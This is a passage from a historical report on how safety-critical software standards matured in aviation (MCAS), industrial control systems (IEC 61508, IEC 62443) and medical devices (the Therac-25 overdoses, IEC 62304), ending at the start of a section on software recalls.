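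In its safety assessment, Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major rather than catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognise it and respond within a few seconds. US investigators later found that Boeing had not tested this assumption with the alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time. The rules allowed a major failure to happen once in 100,000 hours and to result from a single fault, so one sensor was acceptable. If Boeing had classed the activation as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited the design.

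The failure was therefore in the system-level safety assessment and in the FAA's oversight, since the agency had delegated much of the review to Boeing's own employees and did not fully understand the enlarged function. The software standard did not fail by its own measure, because MCAS followed its requirements, and a developer who met all 66 objectives would have delivered a program that pushed the nose down in the same way. But on this defence, "no crash due to software" means only that no crash was caused by coding mistakes, which is a much narrower claim than most passengers would take it to be. The crashes also resulted from the gap between aircraft and software requirements that Rushby had identified in 2011, and review by the manufacturer's own engineers, which Rushby had listed among the possible reasons for success, was part of the problem.

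Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on 27 December 2020 and focused on assessment and oversight. It requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems such as flight controls, gives the agency more control over the company employees who act on its behalf, and limits what the agency can delegate before checking a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react. The act did not replace the software standard. DO-178C is still the current edition, and the FAA still accepts it under a circular it issued before the crashes, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

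## Industrial control systems, 1969 to 2003

Factories and chemical plants took about 31 years to reach a mature standard for safety software, roughly twice as long as aviation. One reason is that for years plant engineers used computers to run processes but kept computers out of emergency shutdown systems.

In the 1960s most automatic machines ran on relays, which are switches that an electric current opens and closes. Engineers set the order of a machine's movements by wiring relays together, so changing the order meant rewiring them. In a 1968 conference paper, Bill Stone of General Motors' automatic transmission division described his plant's problems with reliability and documentation. According to Manufacturing AUTOMATION, Stone wanted an electronic replacement for the relays, and a small team led by the engineer Richard Morley was already building one without knowing of the paper.

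The team's company, Modicon, was selling its controller, the 084, by June 1969, according to PLCdev. Engineers now call such a device a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer whose program does the work of the relays. Control Engineering's *How Programmable Logic Controllers Emerged from Industry Needs* traces the idea to three independent groups, with early deliveries and factory tests in 1969 and 1970, so 1969 is a sound starting date regardless of which group gets the credit. A stricter count could start in 1964, when the first digitally controlled process plants were running, according to Black's *Non Self Acting Safety Systems for the Process Industries*.

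### From running the plant to shutting it down

A hazardous plant usually has a control system, which continuously holds temperatures and pressures near their targets, and a separate protection system, which closes valves or cuts the power when a reading crosses a danger limit. For decades the protection system consisted of relays and mechanical devices such as relief valves. The German company HIMA sold an electronic version called Planar. Engineers fixed its logic by soldering the wires, so it had no program. Process Worldwide's *Smart Safety* reports that Planar received a certificate in 1970 from TÜV, a group of German inspection associations that began by inspecting steam boilers.

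ISA, an American society of automation engineers, dates the first use of ordinary programmable logic controllers (PLCs) for some safety tasks to the 1970s, and PLCs designed for safety to the early 1980s. August Systems, founded in 1978, built a controller in which three microprocessors carried out each action together, according to ABB's *August Systems*. Its competitor Triconex shipped a similar controller, the Tricon, in 1986 and had sold a hundred by 1987. In both designs, two working processors can outvote one that fails, but voting does not correct a mistake in the program that all three run.

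Manufacturers disagree about which programmable safety system was certified first. Schneider Electric's *Milestone Dates* lists the Tricon, which TÜV certified for emergency shutdown in 1991, but HIMA dates the certificate for its programmable H50 to 1986. Whichever came first, most plants were slow to adopt such systems. Brazendale (1995) wrote in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector* that refineries and similar plants had used computers extensively for years but, until recently, not in a direct safety role.

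Fulton and Barrett, who worked for the chemical company Albright & Wilson, explained the caution and argued against it in *P.E.S.*, a paper from the mid-1980s. They thought programmable systems were reliable, but nobody could measure or predict that reliability, and only the largest companies could assess it as the regulator's draft guidance required. Engineers therefore kept a hard-wired back-up.

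Keeping programs out of protection systems avoided one kind of risk but left plants with cruder protection. Fulton and Barrett's best counterexample to this practice was a reactor in which a chemical should react as workers feed it in. If the reaction fails to start, the chemical builds up, and a late start can then release more heat than the cooling system can remove. A relay that trips at a high temperature acts too late, because the excess chemical is already in the vessel. A computer can compare the heat the reaction should have produced with the heat the cooling water has carried away, and stop the feed before the temperature rises.

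### Guidance from Britain, Germany and the United States

In 1981 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, issued a small booklet called *Microprocessors in Industry*. Brazendale, who worked at HSE, says it pointed out how traditional approaches to safety would have to change. It dealt mainly with machinery, according to Black, writing for EEMUA, an association of large companies that buy and run industrial plant.

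EEMUA's members decided in 1983 that process plants needed their own document, but they stopped work early the next year because HSE had announced one. HSE consulted industry on three draft documents in August 1984 (Bell, *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems*, 1986). That December, a minister told Parliament that HSE intended to publish in 1985 (Hansard, 1984). HSE published the guidelines in two parts in 1987, and EEMUA's guide followed in 1989, six years after its members had identified the need.

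Under the 1987 guidelines, assessors were to examine how the safety systems were arranged, how reliable they were and how well the developers had done their work, using what was already accepted in a conventional system as the benchmark. Pearson (1992) explained in *Emergency Shut Down Systems in Onshore and Offshore Process Operations* why new systems were not directly comparable with old ones. A data network checks itself and does far more than a relay circuit, but its failure can also disable many functions at once.

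Many companies also ignored the guidelines. Three and a half years after they were published, Jones reported in *Computers in Chemical Plant* that HSE's inspectors were still finding vague specifications, out-of-date diagrams and poor workmanship. Jones worried that suppliers were already promoting expert systems and neural computers when companies had not mastered "first generation computer technology".

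Germany's standards body, DIN, took a more formal approach. DIN V 19250, from 1989, sorted protective equipment into eight classes by risk, and DIN V VDE 0801, from 1990, listed measures for computers with safety tasks. The "V" marks a prestandard, which DIN publishes for use before reaching full agreement on it. exida, which certifies safety equipment, calls VDE 0801 "perhaps the first functional safety standard" and says people considered it law in Germany. Brazendale still described VDE 0801 as a draft in 1995, though TÜV was using it to certify safety PLCs.

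"Functional safety" means safety that depends on a system acting correctly when it has to. *How functional safety helps to save lives* (Erdmann, 2008) gives the example of an airbag, which provides functional safety, unlike a seatbelt.

American engineers proposed a standard to ISA in the early 1980s. The industry had not yet agreed which steps a project should include, how to decide what performance a system needed, or how to model its hardware and software. The committee first covered only the programmable controller, then added sensors and valves in the early 1990s. After ten years of deliberation, ISA released S84.01 in February 1996, with about 40 pages of standard and almost 60 of informative annexes.

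### Why IEC 61508 took fifteen years

In 1985 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), through which national committees agree on electrical equipment standards, set up a task group to judge whether one standard could cover safety-related computers in every industry. Ron Bell, an HSE engineer, chaired it. According to Ron Bell Consulting, he then chaired one of the two working groups that wrote the standard. One group drafted rules for software and the other for whole systems.

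Bell described the problems that prompted this work in *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011), an article in the ILO's encyclopaedia of occupational safety that was written before the standard was finished. During the 1980s, companies planned the change to computers badly, specified safety requirements inadequately and lacked proper procedures for checking software. Their documents often did not match what was in the plant.

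By June 1990, the IEC's draft standard already had integrity levels and covered a system's whole life cycle, as *An overview of IEC draft standard* (Bell and Smith, 1990) describes. But the IEC did not publish Part 1 of *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998) until December 1998, according to its cover, and the last of the seven parts came out in 2000. The drafters therefore spent about a third of the fifteen years reaching the central concepts and the rest turning them into a text that everyone could accept.

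Part of that work was technical. In 1992 Pearson considered integrity levels a sound concept but thought it would be hard to decide which level each application needed and which methods would achieve it. The committee also had to reconcile existing national approaches. By 1995 Brazendale saw these converging, since the draft's hardware rules resembled the German ones and the American standard closely matched the draft, though it contained less about management.

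Committee work is also slow, and expensive for participants. In the mailing-list discussion *IEC 61508 and cybersecurity*, a participant in a later revision estimated that taking part cost about €23,000 a year, including a month of working time. Bell told Erdmann that the revisers had to weigh each technical change against its effect on existing users. The second edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), came twelve years after the first. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* lists the third as expected in early 2027. Later editions have taken about as long as the original, even though the revisers started with a finished text.

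### When the standard matured

IEC 61508 is a "basic safety publication", so committees writing standards for particular industries are supposed to build on it. The IEC published a version for process plants, IEC 61511, in 2003. ISA adopted that version in 2004 with one added sentence. Other committees adapted IEC 61508 for railways, nuclear plants and machinery, and carmakers later did the same in ISO 26262.

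Ladkin (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, points out that compliance is voluntary in Britain and the United States, but regulators have given the standards considerable weight. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has written that it considers both editions of ISA's standard recognised good engineering practice. In Britain, according to a message by Ladkin in *Third White Paper*, HSE uses conformance with IEC 61508 as a criterion when deciding whether to prosecute. Process Engineering's *Safety standards* (2002) reported that the international standard was widely accepted and had replaced HSE's own guidelines in practice.

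| End of the delay | From first PLC on sale, 1969 | From first safety PLCs, about 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| HSE booklet, 1981 | 12 years | 1 year |
| HSE guidelines, 1987 | 18 years | 7 years |
| ISA S84.01, 1996 | 27 years | 16 years |
| IEC 61508, first parts, 1998 | 29 years | 18 years |
| IEC 61508, complete, 2000 | 31 years | 20 years |
| IEC 61511 for process plants, 2003 | 34 years | 23 years |

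The first guidance came after 12 years, or 18 if the 1981 booklet is considered too thin to count. Maturity is best dated to 2000, when Part 2, which contains the requirements for hardware and complete systems, was published. That gives a delay of 31 years. The date is slightly early, because the evidence of broad acceptance comes from 2002, and 2003 would be a reasonable choice for chemical plants alone. Counting from the first safety PLCs shortens the delay to 20 years, which is still longer than aviation's 14.

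### How IEC 61508 works

For each hazard of a reactor or other equipment, the engineers estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. They then compare the risk with the tolerable level, which IEC 61508 leaves each country's law to set. Britain requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", and Bell explained to Erdmann that a company can reject a further precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

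Where the risk is too high, the engineers specify safety functions, such as opening a water valve when the temperature reaches a set value. Each function gets a safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, the level sets a range for the chance that it fails when needed. For a function in more frequent or constant use, the level sets a range for the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

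| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 to 1 in 100,000,000 |

Suppose a reactor's control system lets the pressure climb dangerously once in ten years, and the tolerable rate of explosions is 0.00002 a year, or one in 50,000 years. The shutdown system may fail on at most 0.00002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0002 of these occasions, or 1 in 5,000, so it needs SIL 3. If the reactor also has an independent relief valve that works nine times out of ten, the shutdown system may fail up to 1 time in 500, and SIL 2 is enough. Under the 1995 draft that Brazendale describes, a company could not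 claim a rate lower than once in ten years for an ordinary control system unless it had also qualified that system under the standard.

The engineers then have to show that the hardware can meet the target. Suppose a shut-off valve sticks open once in 50 years and nobody notices until the yearly test. A fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the chance that the valve is stuck when needed is 1/50 × 1/2, or 1 in 100, which is far higher than the target of 1 in 5,000.

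Two such valves in the same pipe would both be stuck about 1 time in 7,500 if they failed independently. (This is somewhat worse than 1 in 10,000, the square of 1 in 100, because both are most likely to be stuck just before a test.) If 1 failure in 20 has a cause that affects both valves, such as dirt in the pipe, the figure rises to about 1 in 1,600. That is still within the SIL 3 range but misses the reactor's target by a factor of three, even before counting failures of the sensors and the controller.

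Engineers call this a common cause failure. Pearson's example is the drilling rig *Ocean Ranger*, which sank off Canada in 1982, killing all 84 of its crew, after a storm broke a window and seawater got into the panel that controlled its ballast. Brazendale's draft therefore let engineers combine the levels of different safety systems only if the systems were diverse, for example by measuring different quantities and operating different equipment. Otherwise, engineers had to analyse what the systems could have in common.

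This arithmetic doesn't cover mistakes in the program. To limit those, IEC 61508, like DO-178B, sets requirements for how software is developed. Its tables recommend techniques for specification, design and testing, with stronger recommendations at higher SILs. At SIL 4, an independent organisation has to assess the work.

Easton (2024), in *How Functional Safety has and is impacting the modern world*, credits the standard with greatly improving how companies manage safety systems, but lists many early difficulties. Instrument engineers treated it as their own territory, and process and mechanical engineers did not take part for several years. Easton also cites research suggesting that teams over- or under-designed safety functions by as much as 50 per cent in some cases. Removing an excessive safeguard is hard because a company has to persuade a regulator that this is an improvement.

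### Thirty-four incidents

HSE collected reports of incidents involving control systems and published an analysis of 34 of them as *Out of Control* in 1995. According to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, the primary causes were:

- inadequate specification, 44 per cent
- changes after the system entered service, 20 per cent
- design and implementation, 15 per cent
- operation and maintenance, 15 per cent
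- installation and commissioning, 6 per cent

These percentages correspond to about 15, 7, 5, 5 and 2 incidents. Brazendale acknowledged that the sample was too small to be statistically significant, though studies of software had also found that most faults began in the specification. The sample also included only incidents that came to HSE's attention, which may not be typical.

Jones's account of an early group of the reports shows that "specification" covered hazards nobody had recognised, which made up more than 10 per cent of the causes, and poor safety integrity, such as the lack of a back-up or safety device, which made up more than 30 per cent. A perfectly coded controller would not have helped in these cases, because nobody had decided that the plant needed protection or how good that protection had to be. IEC 61508 requires both decisions before design begins. The study also supports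 the standard's rules on later modifications, because changes to a working system caused more incidents than the original design did.

HSE left the analysis unchanged in the second edition of *Out of control* (2003) and said its lessons still applied. No comparable count exists from after the standard, so the study shows that IEC 61508 was aimed at real causes but not whether it reduced them.

### Flixborough, Seveso, Bhopal and Piper Alpha

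Four disasters shaped the law on hazardous plants in these years, none of them caused by a programming error. On 1 June 1974 a temporary pipe failed at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, and the explosion killed 28 people. Parliament was already considering the Health and Safety at Work Act, which created the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), and passed it the next month. In July 1976 a chemical reactor near Seveso, Italy, released dioxin over the surrounding towns. The European Community responded in 1982 with a directive that required operators of the most hazardous sites to show they had identified the dangers and taken precautions.

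Britain applied the directive through regulations in 1984. Jones explains that a company with computerised plant controls then had to convince inspectors that it understood the system and its limitations, and had dealt properly with installation, maintenance and training. The law thus required companies to provide assurance when the only official guidance on computers was the 1981 booklet.

A leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in December 1984. American chemical engineers set up a Center for Chemical Process Safety the following year, and it later published guidelines on automation. Congress ordered a federal rule on process safety in 1990, and OSHA issued it in 1992. The rule requires companies to follow recognised good engineering practice but does not specify what that means for a shutdown system. OSHA later clarified this in letters about the ISA standard.

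On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. After Lord Cullen's public inquiry, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation. New regulations would set objectives instead of detailed rules. Pearson noted that this suited the IEC drafts, which were also based on the hazards of each installation. The disaster therefore increased demand for a method that committees were already writing.

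Easton attributes the work on standards such as IEC 61508 to a series of incidents with computer control that went back to the 1960s. This fits the dates better than Ladkin's suspicion that Piper Alpha and the King's Cross underground station fire of 1987 set it off. Both disasters came too late, because HSE's booklet came out in 1981 and the IEC's task group began in 1985. The earlier incidents were mostly small. Pearson knew of two British cases of data overload. In one, an overloaded processor led to a release of flammable or toxic material. In the other, a flood of alarms overwhelmed refinery operators, and fires and explosions followed. Pearson still judged accidents caused by computers to be relatively rare.

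### Protection against attack

The calculations in IEC 61508 assume that nobody is trying to make the system fail. An attacker can disable two independent safeguards on the same day, and nobody can predict this from past failure rates. According to Jones, suppliers could already diagnose and adjust equipment from another country by about 1991, and HSE advised "utmost caution". HSE was concerned about accidents and legal responsibility, and Jones did not mention sabotage.

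In 2002, ISA formed ISA99, a committee on control system security. The committee published its first technical reports in 2004 and its first standard in 2007. The IEC and ISA later developed this work into the IEC 62443 series. Under these standards, engineers divide a plant's network into zones, control the connections between them, and assign each zone a security level from 1 to 4. The levels correspond to types of attacker, from someone who causes a breach by accident to a skilled group with large resources, and don't specify failure rates.

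In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had altered PLCs at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It changed the speed of the centrifuges, damaging many of them, while operators saw normal readings. Stuxnet showed that an attacker could cause physical damage through a PLC, and many companies that had treated security as an office computing problem began securing their plants. The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016, required its users to carry out a security risk assessment of the protection system.

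The following year attackers installed malicious software, now called Triton, on the protection system itself, the Tricon safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down in August 2017, which led investigators to the intrusion. Nobody was hurt. A key switch on the controller had been in the position that allows reprogramming. Schneider Electric, which had bought the controllers' maker, Triconex, in 2014, advised customers to keep the switch locked in the running position and to isolate safety networks.

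The IEC completed the central parts of IEC 62443 in 2020 with the part on risk assessment, having published those on secure development in 2018 and component security in 2019. Counting from 1969, security guidance took 35 years to appear and a reasonably complete standard took 51. Counting from 1991, when remote adjustment was already in use, they took 13 and 29 years. ISA99 began eight years before anyone discovered Stuxnet, so the attacks did not prompt the work, though they gave companies a strong reason to use it.

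Standards may not have matured even by 2020. In 2018 the software engineer Martyn Thomas called IEC 61508 a decent standard for the 1980s that no longer suited a world with far more software and a growing threat of attack (quoted in the mailing-list discussion *Collected stopgap measures*). In 2024 Easton wrote that safety systems needed security built into their design, and that standards were still "struggling to keep pace".

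## Medical device software, 1970s to 2006

Chemical engineers kept hard-wired back-ups for their computers because nobody could measure how reliable a program was. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) left many such back-ups out of its Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, which gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Medical device makers had no mature software standard until 2006, about 34 years after work began on the first Therac program and 21 years after the first overdose.

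The starting date is approximate because computers entered medical devices as accessories. In the early 1970s AECL and a French company, CGR, added a minicomputer to two of CGR's existing machines to make the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. The computer made the machines more convenient, but the hardware could work without it. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) dates the Therac-6 software to 1972. Sales must have started somewhat later, so delays counted from 1972 are slightly too long. On the other hand, a London hospital had already used a computer to build an image of a patient's brain in 1971, in the first CT scan. A stricter count could start in late 1982, when AECL began selling a machine that relied mainly on software to keep patients safe.

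### Market entry by equivalence

A 1938 law, passed after a drug disaster, gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) some authority over devices, but makers needed no permission to sell a device until Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976. The amendments sorted devices into three classes. Class I devices, such as bedpans, need only general controls. Class II devices, such as syringes, must also meet performance standards. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, normally need the FDA's approval after rigorous testing.

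A manufacturer could avoid that testing by showing that a new device was equivalent to one already on the market. According to the ComputingCases.org teaching page *FDA*, about 94 per cent of devices took this route in 1984.

Equivalence is a reasonable test for a syringe, because a slightly different syringe behaves only slightly differently, but a small change to a program can have large effects. In *Trustworthy Medical Device Software*, Fu (2011) wanted the FDA to clarify what equivalence means for software.

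The Therac-25 entered the US market as a Class II device on the grounds that it was equivalent to existing devices, and its software was based on the software of earlier Theracs. But the Therac-20 had hardware that stopped the beam when something was wrong, so the Therac-20's good record did not show that the same code would be safe without that hardware.

### A machine that relied on its software

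The Therac-25 treated tumours with electrons or, for deep tumours, X-rays. It made X-rays by firing electrons at a target, and a cone-shaped filter then evened out the beam. The filter absorbed so much of the beam that X-ray treatment needed about 100 times the electron current of electron treatment. A turntable moved the right equipment into place: magnets to spread the electrons, the target and filter for X-rays, or a mirror and lamp for lining up the patient. If the machine fired at the current used for X-rays with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a concentrated beam.

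On the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. An interlock stops a machine from acting until some condition is met. On the Therac-25, AECL relied on software for much of this protection. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from the Therac-6 code. The programmer also borrowed routines from the Therac-20, apparently without the quality assurance manager's knowledge. The company produced very little documentation and tested the software mostly as part of the whole machine. The manager told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

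AECL's safety analysis of March 1983 left out programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them and that programs do not wear out. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 1 in 100 billion and gave no justification. The analysis covered random failures but not systematic ones, although the machine's safety depended mainly on a program.

Operators had little chance of noticing a fault. Error messages were only the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, and the operator's manual did not explain the numbers. After most malfunctions the machine paused, and the operator could resume up to five times by pressing the P key. At one clinic the machine reported about 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator testified that the training had made an overdose seem virtually impossible.

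### Six overdoses and the company's denials

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. A normal single treatment is about 200 rads (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation). The doses in the table are estimates because, according to Leveson and Turner, clinics got widely differing results when they reproduced the faults.

| Date | Place | Estimated dose, rads | Effect on the patient | AECL's first explanation |
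|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000 to 20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | The machine could not have done it |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000 to 17,000 | Severe hip damage; died of cancer in November | A faulty switch |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but lower | Chronic ulcer, later repaired with skin grafts | The machine could not have done it |
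| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500 to 25,000 | Paralysis; died after five months | An electrical problem |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Up to 25,000 | Brain injury; died after three weeks | None until the hospital reproduced the fault |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000 to 10,000 | Died in April of complications | A software fault, found after a week of hardware checks |

After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading them. Three days later, AECL's engineers said the machine could not. The patient sued in November 1985, but AECL still did not investigate.

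In Hamilton the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose", so the operator pressed P. This repeated until the machine shut down after the fifth pause. AECL could not reproduce the fault but suspected a switch that reported the turntable's position. It modified the design and told hospitals that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or at least 100,000 times, but admitted to the FDA that it was not sure of the cause. Canada's radiation regulator wanted a full shutdown after any dose-rate malfunction, but AECL only cut the number of permitted retries from five to three. It also did not install the independent turntable sensor that the regulator and the hospital's consultant had asked for.

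The 100,000-fold claim itself did harm. When a patient in Yakima developed a striped burn that December, the staff did not believe that such a safe machine could be responsible. They X-rayed the patient's heating pad, but its wires did not match the stripes. AECL wrote that neither a malfunction nor an operator's mistake could have caused the injury, and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although it already knew about the Hamilton case.

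In Tyler on 21 March 1986, the operator typed "x" for X-ray instead of "e" for electron, then moved the cursor up and corrected it. The machine stopped with "Malfunction 54" and displayed a dose far below the prescribed one, so the operator pressed P to continue. The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up from the table when the beam came on again. The operator could not see or hear this because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day and said it could not overdose anyone, and the hospital started using it again on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same correction for another patient, and the machine displayed "Malfunction 54" again.

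This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, took the machine out of service and worked with the operator, who remembered every keystroke. They found that the fault appeared only when someone edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

### Two mistakes in the program

The Tyler fault came from two parts of the program that ran at the same time. One read the treatment mode and set the beam strength, which included about eight seconds of adjusting magnets. Because of a mistake, it checked for corrections only at the start of those eight seconds. The other moved the turntable according to the latest entry. If the operator changed the mode from "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position but the beam stayed at the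 X-ray setting. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which task finishes first.

The 1987 Yakima fault was an overflow. While the operator set up a treatment, the program repeatedly added 1 to a counter, and any value other than zero caused another routine to check the turntable. The counter occupied one byte, which can hold only the numbers 0 to 255, so it returned to zero on every 256th pass and the program skipped the check. If the operator pressed the "set" button at that moment, the beam could come on with the lamp and mirror still in place. A press at a random moment would coincide with a skipped check about once in 256 times. AECL corrected the fault by setting the counter to a fixed value instead of adding to it.

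Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, found that the Therac-20 had the same fault that had killed patients in Tyler. Fuses blew whenever a new class of students began to use the machine, because they edited their entries in unusual ways. The machine's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the fault was only a nuisance.

The software was also highly reliable, in that it seldom failed. Leveson's *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to the book *Safeware*, notes that the software worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone, and argues that this record made AECL complacent. The case strongly supports Leveson's general warning against treating reliability as safety.

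### What the FDA could and could not require

The FDA learned of the Tyler accidents from the Texas health department. The law required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. A government study later found that the FDA heard about fewer than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment failures in hospitals.

On 15 April 1986 AECL sent hospitals a letter telling them to remove the cap of the Therac-25's cursor-up key and tape over the switch. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective, which allowed it to demand a better warning and a corrective action plan subject to its approval. It could also publicly recommend that hospitals stop using the machine, but it could not order a recall.

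The FDA's reviewers then had no standard for what evidence would show that the software was safe, so they worked out their requirements objection by objection, in letters to AECL. They asked for requirements documents, an analysis of how each change affected the rest of the program, and a test plan. AECL answered that "no single test plan and report exists for the software". The reviewers also insisted on rigorous testing after every future modification.

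Correcting the Therac-25 was slow, and hospitals continued to treat patients with it. AECL, its manufacturer, submitted its first correction plan in June 1986 and had still not installed the changes when the sixth overdose occurred in January 1987. AECL's quality assurance manager said the changes would have prevented that overdose.

On 10 February 1987 the FDA asked AECL to recommend that hospitals stop routine use of the Therac-25, and Canada did the same. Leveson and Turner give the machine's users much of the credit for the eventual solution. The users met the company and both countries' regulators in March, and together they agreed on a list of changes in one day. AECL issued the fifth and final revision of its plan in July. The important additions were in hardware, including a circuit that cut off the beam after one excessive pulse and an independent sensor for the turntable. Ed Miller,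 an FDA official, wrote that the agency could not be certain it had found every software fault but was confident that the added hardware and software safety features would prevent a catastrophe.

### From a draft policy to IEC 62304

The FDA published a draft policy on computer products in September 1987. It mainly explained which programs counted as medical devices, so the August 1991 guidance for reviewers is a better candidate for the first guidance. Reviewers were to rate each device's software as a minor, moderate or major concern, and to expect more documents for higher ratings.

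According to the FDA, poor design caused 45 to 50 per cent of all device recalls from 1985 to 1989. The agency's rules had covered how companies manufactured devices, but not how they designed them. Congress passed the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which let the FDA regulate design as well. The act also required hospitals to report serious incidents and gave the FDA the power to order recalls.

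The FDA used its new authority to require "design controls" in a regulation that it published on 7 October 1996 and that took effect on 1 June 1997. The controls require a manufacturer to plan a design, write down its requirements, review it, and check the result against the requirements and the users' needs. They cover device software in every device class. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) has since revised the regulation.

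Manufacturers then asked what the controls meant for software. FDA answered in *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002), which replaced a draft from June 1997. FDA advised companies to check software throughout its life cycle and to do more where the risk is greater. But it recommended no particular life cycle or technique, and it conceded that "a developer cannot test forever" and that it is hard to know how much evidence is enough.

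In 1996 the IEC published IEC 60601-1-4, a standard for medical electrical equipment with programmable parts. It required risk management and a defined development process, but did not cover software sold on its own. In 2001 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, a US body, published SW68, on the life cycle of medical device software. The IEC then based an international standard, IEC 62304, on SW68 and published it in 2006.

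| End of the delay | From Therac-6 software, 1972 | From Therac-25 on sale, 1982 | From first overdose, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft policy, 1987 | 15 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| FDA reviewer guidance, 1991 | 19 years | 9 years | 6 years |
| IEC 60601-1-4, 1996 | 24 years | 14 years | 11 years |
| Design controls in force, 1997 | 25 years | 15 years | 12 years |
| AAMI SW68, 2001 | 29 years | 19 years | 16 years |
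| FDA validation guidance, 2002 | 30 years | 20 years | 17 years |
| IEC 62304, 2006 | 34 years | 24 years | 21 years |

The delay to first guidance was therefore about 19 years, and the delay to maturity, reached with IEC 62304 in 2006, was about 34. IEC 62304 counts as mature because it sets requirements an assessor can check one by one, and authorities in several regions accept it. For the United States alone, 2001 or 2002 would be a reasonable date for maturity, but SW68 was a national standard and the FDA's guidance was too general for an outsider to check line by line. The European Union gave IEC 62304 formal status under its device laws in 2008, so a strict reading of the acceptance test would add two years to the delay to maturity.

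On either reading, medical devices took much longer than aviation's 14 years. One likely reason is the number and variety of manufacturers. Frank Houston of the FDA observed in 1985 that much life-critical software came from small firms that knew little of software engineering or resisted it. The FDA also considered medical devices too varied for one document to specify everything a company must do. The equivalence route probably contributed too, since a company whose device had an acceptable predecessor needed to produce less new evidence. Users had noticed the problem by 1979, when, according to Leveson and Turner, American medical physicists set up a task group on computers in radiotherapy, six years before the first overdose.

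### The three safety classes of IEC 62304

IEC 62304 uses three integrity levels, called safety classes. The manufacturer assigns the software a class based on the worst injury its failure could cause, and each higher class adds requirements to those of the class below.

| Class | Worst possible harm | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| A | No injury | Plan the development, write requirements, control versions, investigate reported problems and manage later changes |
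| B | An injury that is not serious | Also document the overall structure, check each unit of code, and test the units together |
| C | Death or serious injury | Also write and check a detailed design for each unit, and examine the code for faults such as wrong event order and memory overflow |

A 2015 amendment extended testing of the complete software to Class A and clarified how to account for protection outside the software.

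An infusion pump feeds a drug into a patient's vein. Fu describes one whose software registered a single key press as two and read 20 millilitres as 200. To classify such software, the manufacturer must assume that it will fail, however unlikely a failure seems. A tenfold overdose of some drugs can kill, so the software belongs in Class C. If a separate mechanical valve limited the flow to a rate that could cause only a mild reaction, the manufacturer could move the software to Class B.

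The class therefore depends on the device as well as the code. The routine behind the Tyler deaths would have been Class C in a Therac-25, but could have been in a lower class in a Therac-20, whose circuits blocked the beam. Event order and memory overflow were also the two problems in the Therac-25's program, so a developer working to Class C would at least have had to look for them. The developer might not have found them, since Leveson judges in *Medical Devices* that standard testing would most likely have missed both.

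Fu mainly criticizes IEC 62304 for covering how a company develops software but not whether its requirements are right, because many faults begin in the requirements. The pump's developer could follow every step in the standard and never write the most useful requirement, that the pump must stop when the dose exceeds the prescription.

The IEC circulated a draft second edition for voting in October 2019, according to IEC's *Health software* (2021), but withdrew the project around the end of 2021 and then started again. NSF's *IEC 62304, Draft of the 2nd Edition* (2025) reports that the new draft replaces the three classes with two levels, one for Class A and one for B and C together, and extends the standard to other health software. In July 2026 the Johner Institute, a consultancy, reported that the committee had received almost 1,500 comments and was preparing another draft. The institute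 expected publication perhaps in 2029, which would be 23 years after the first edition.

### Software recalls, 1983 to 2005

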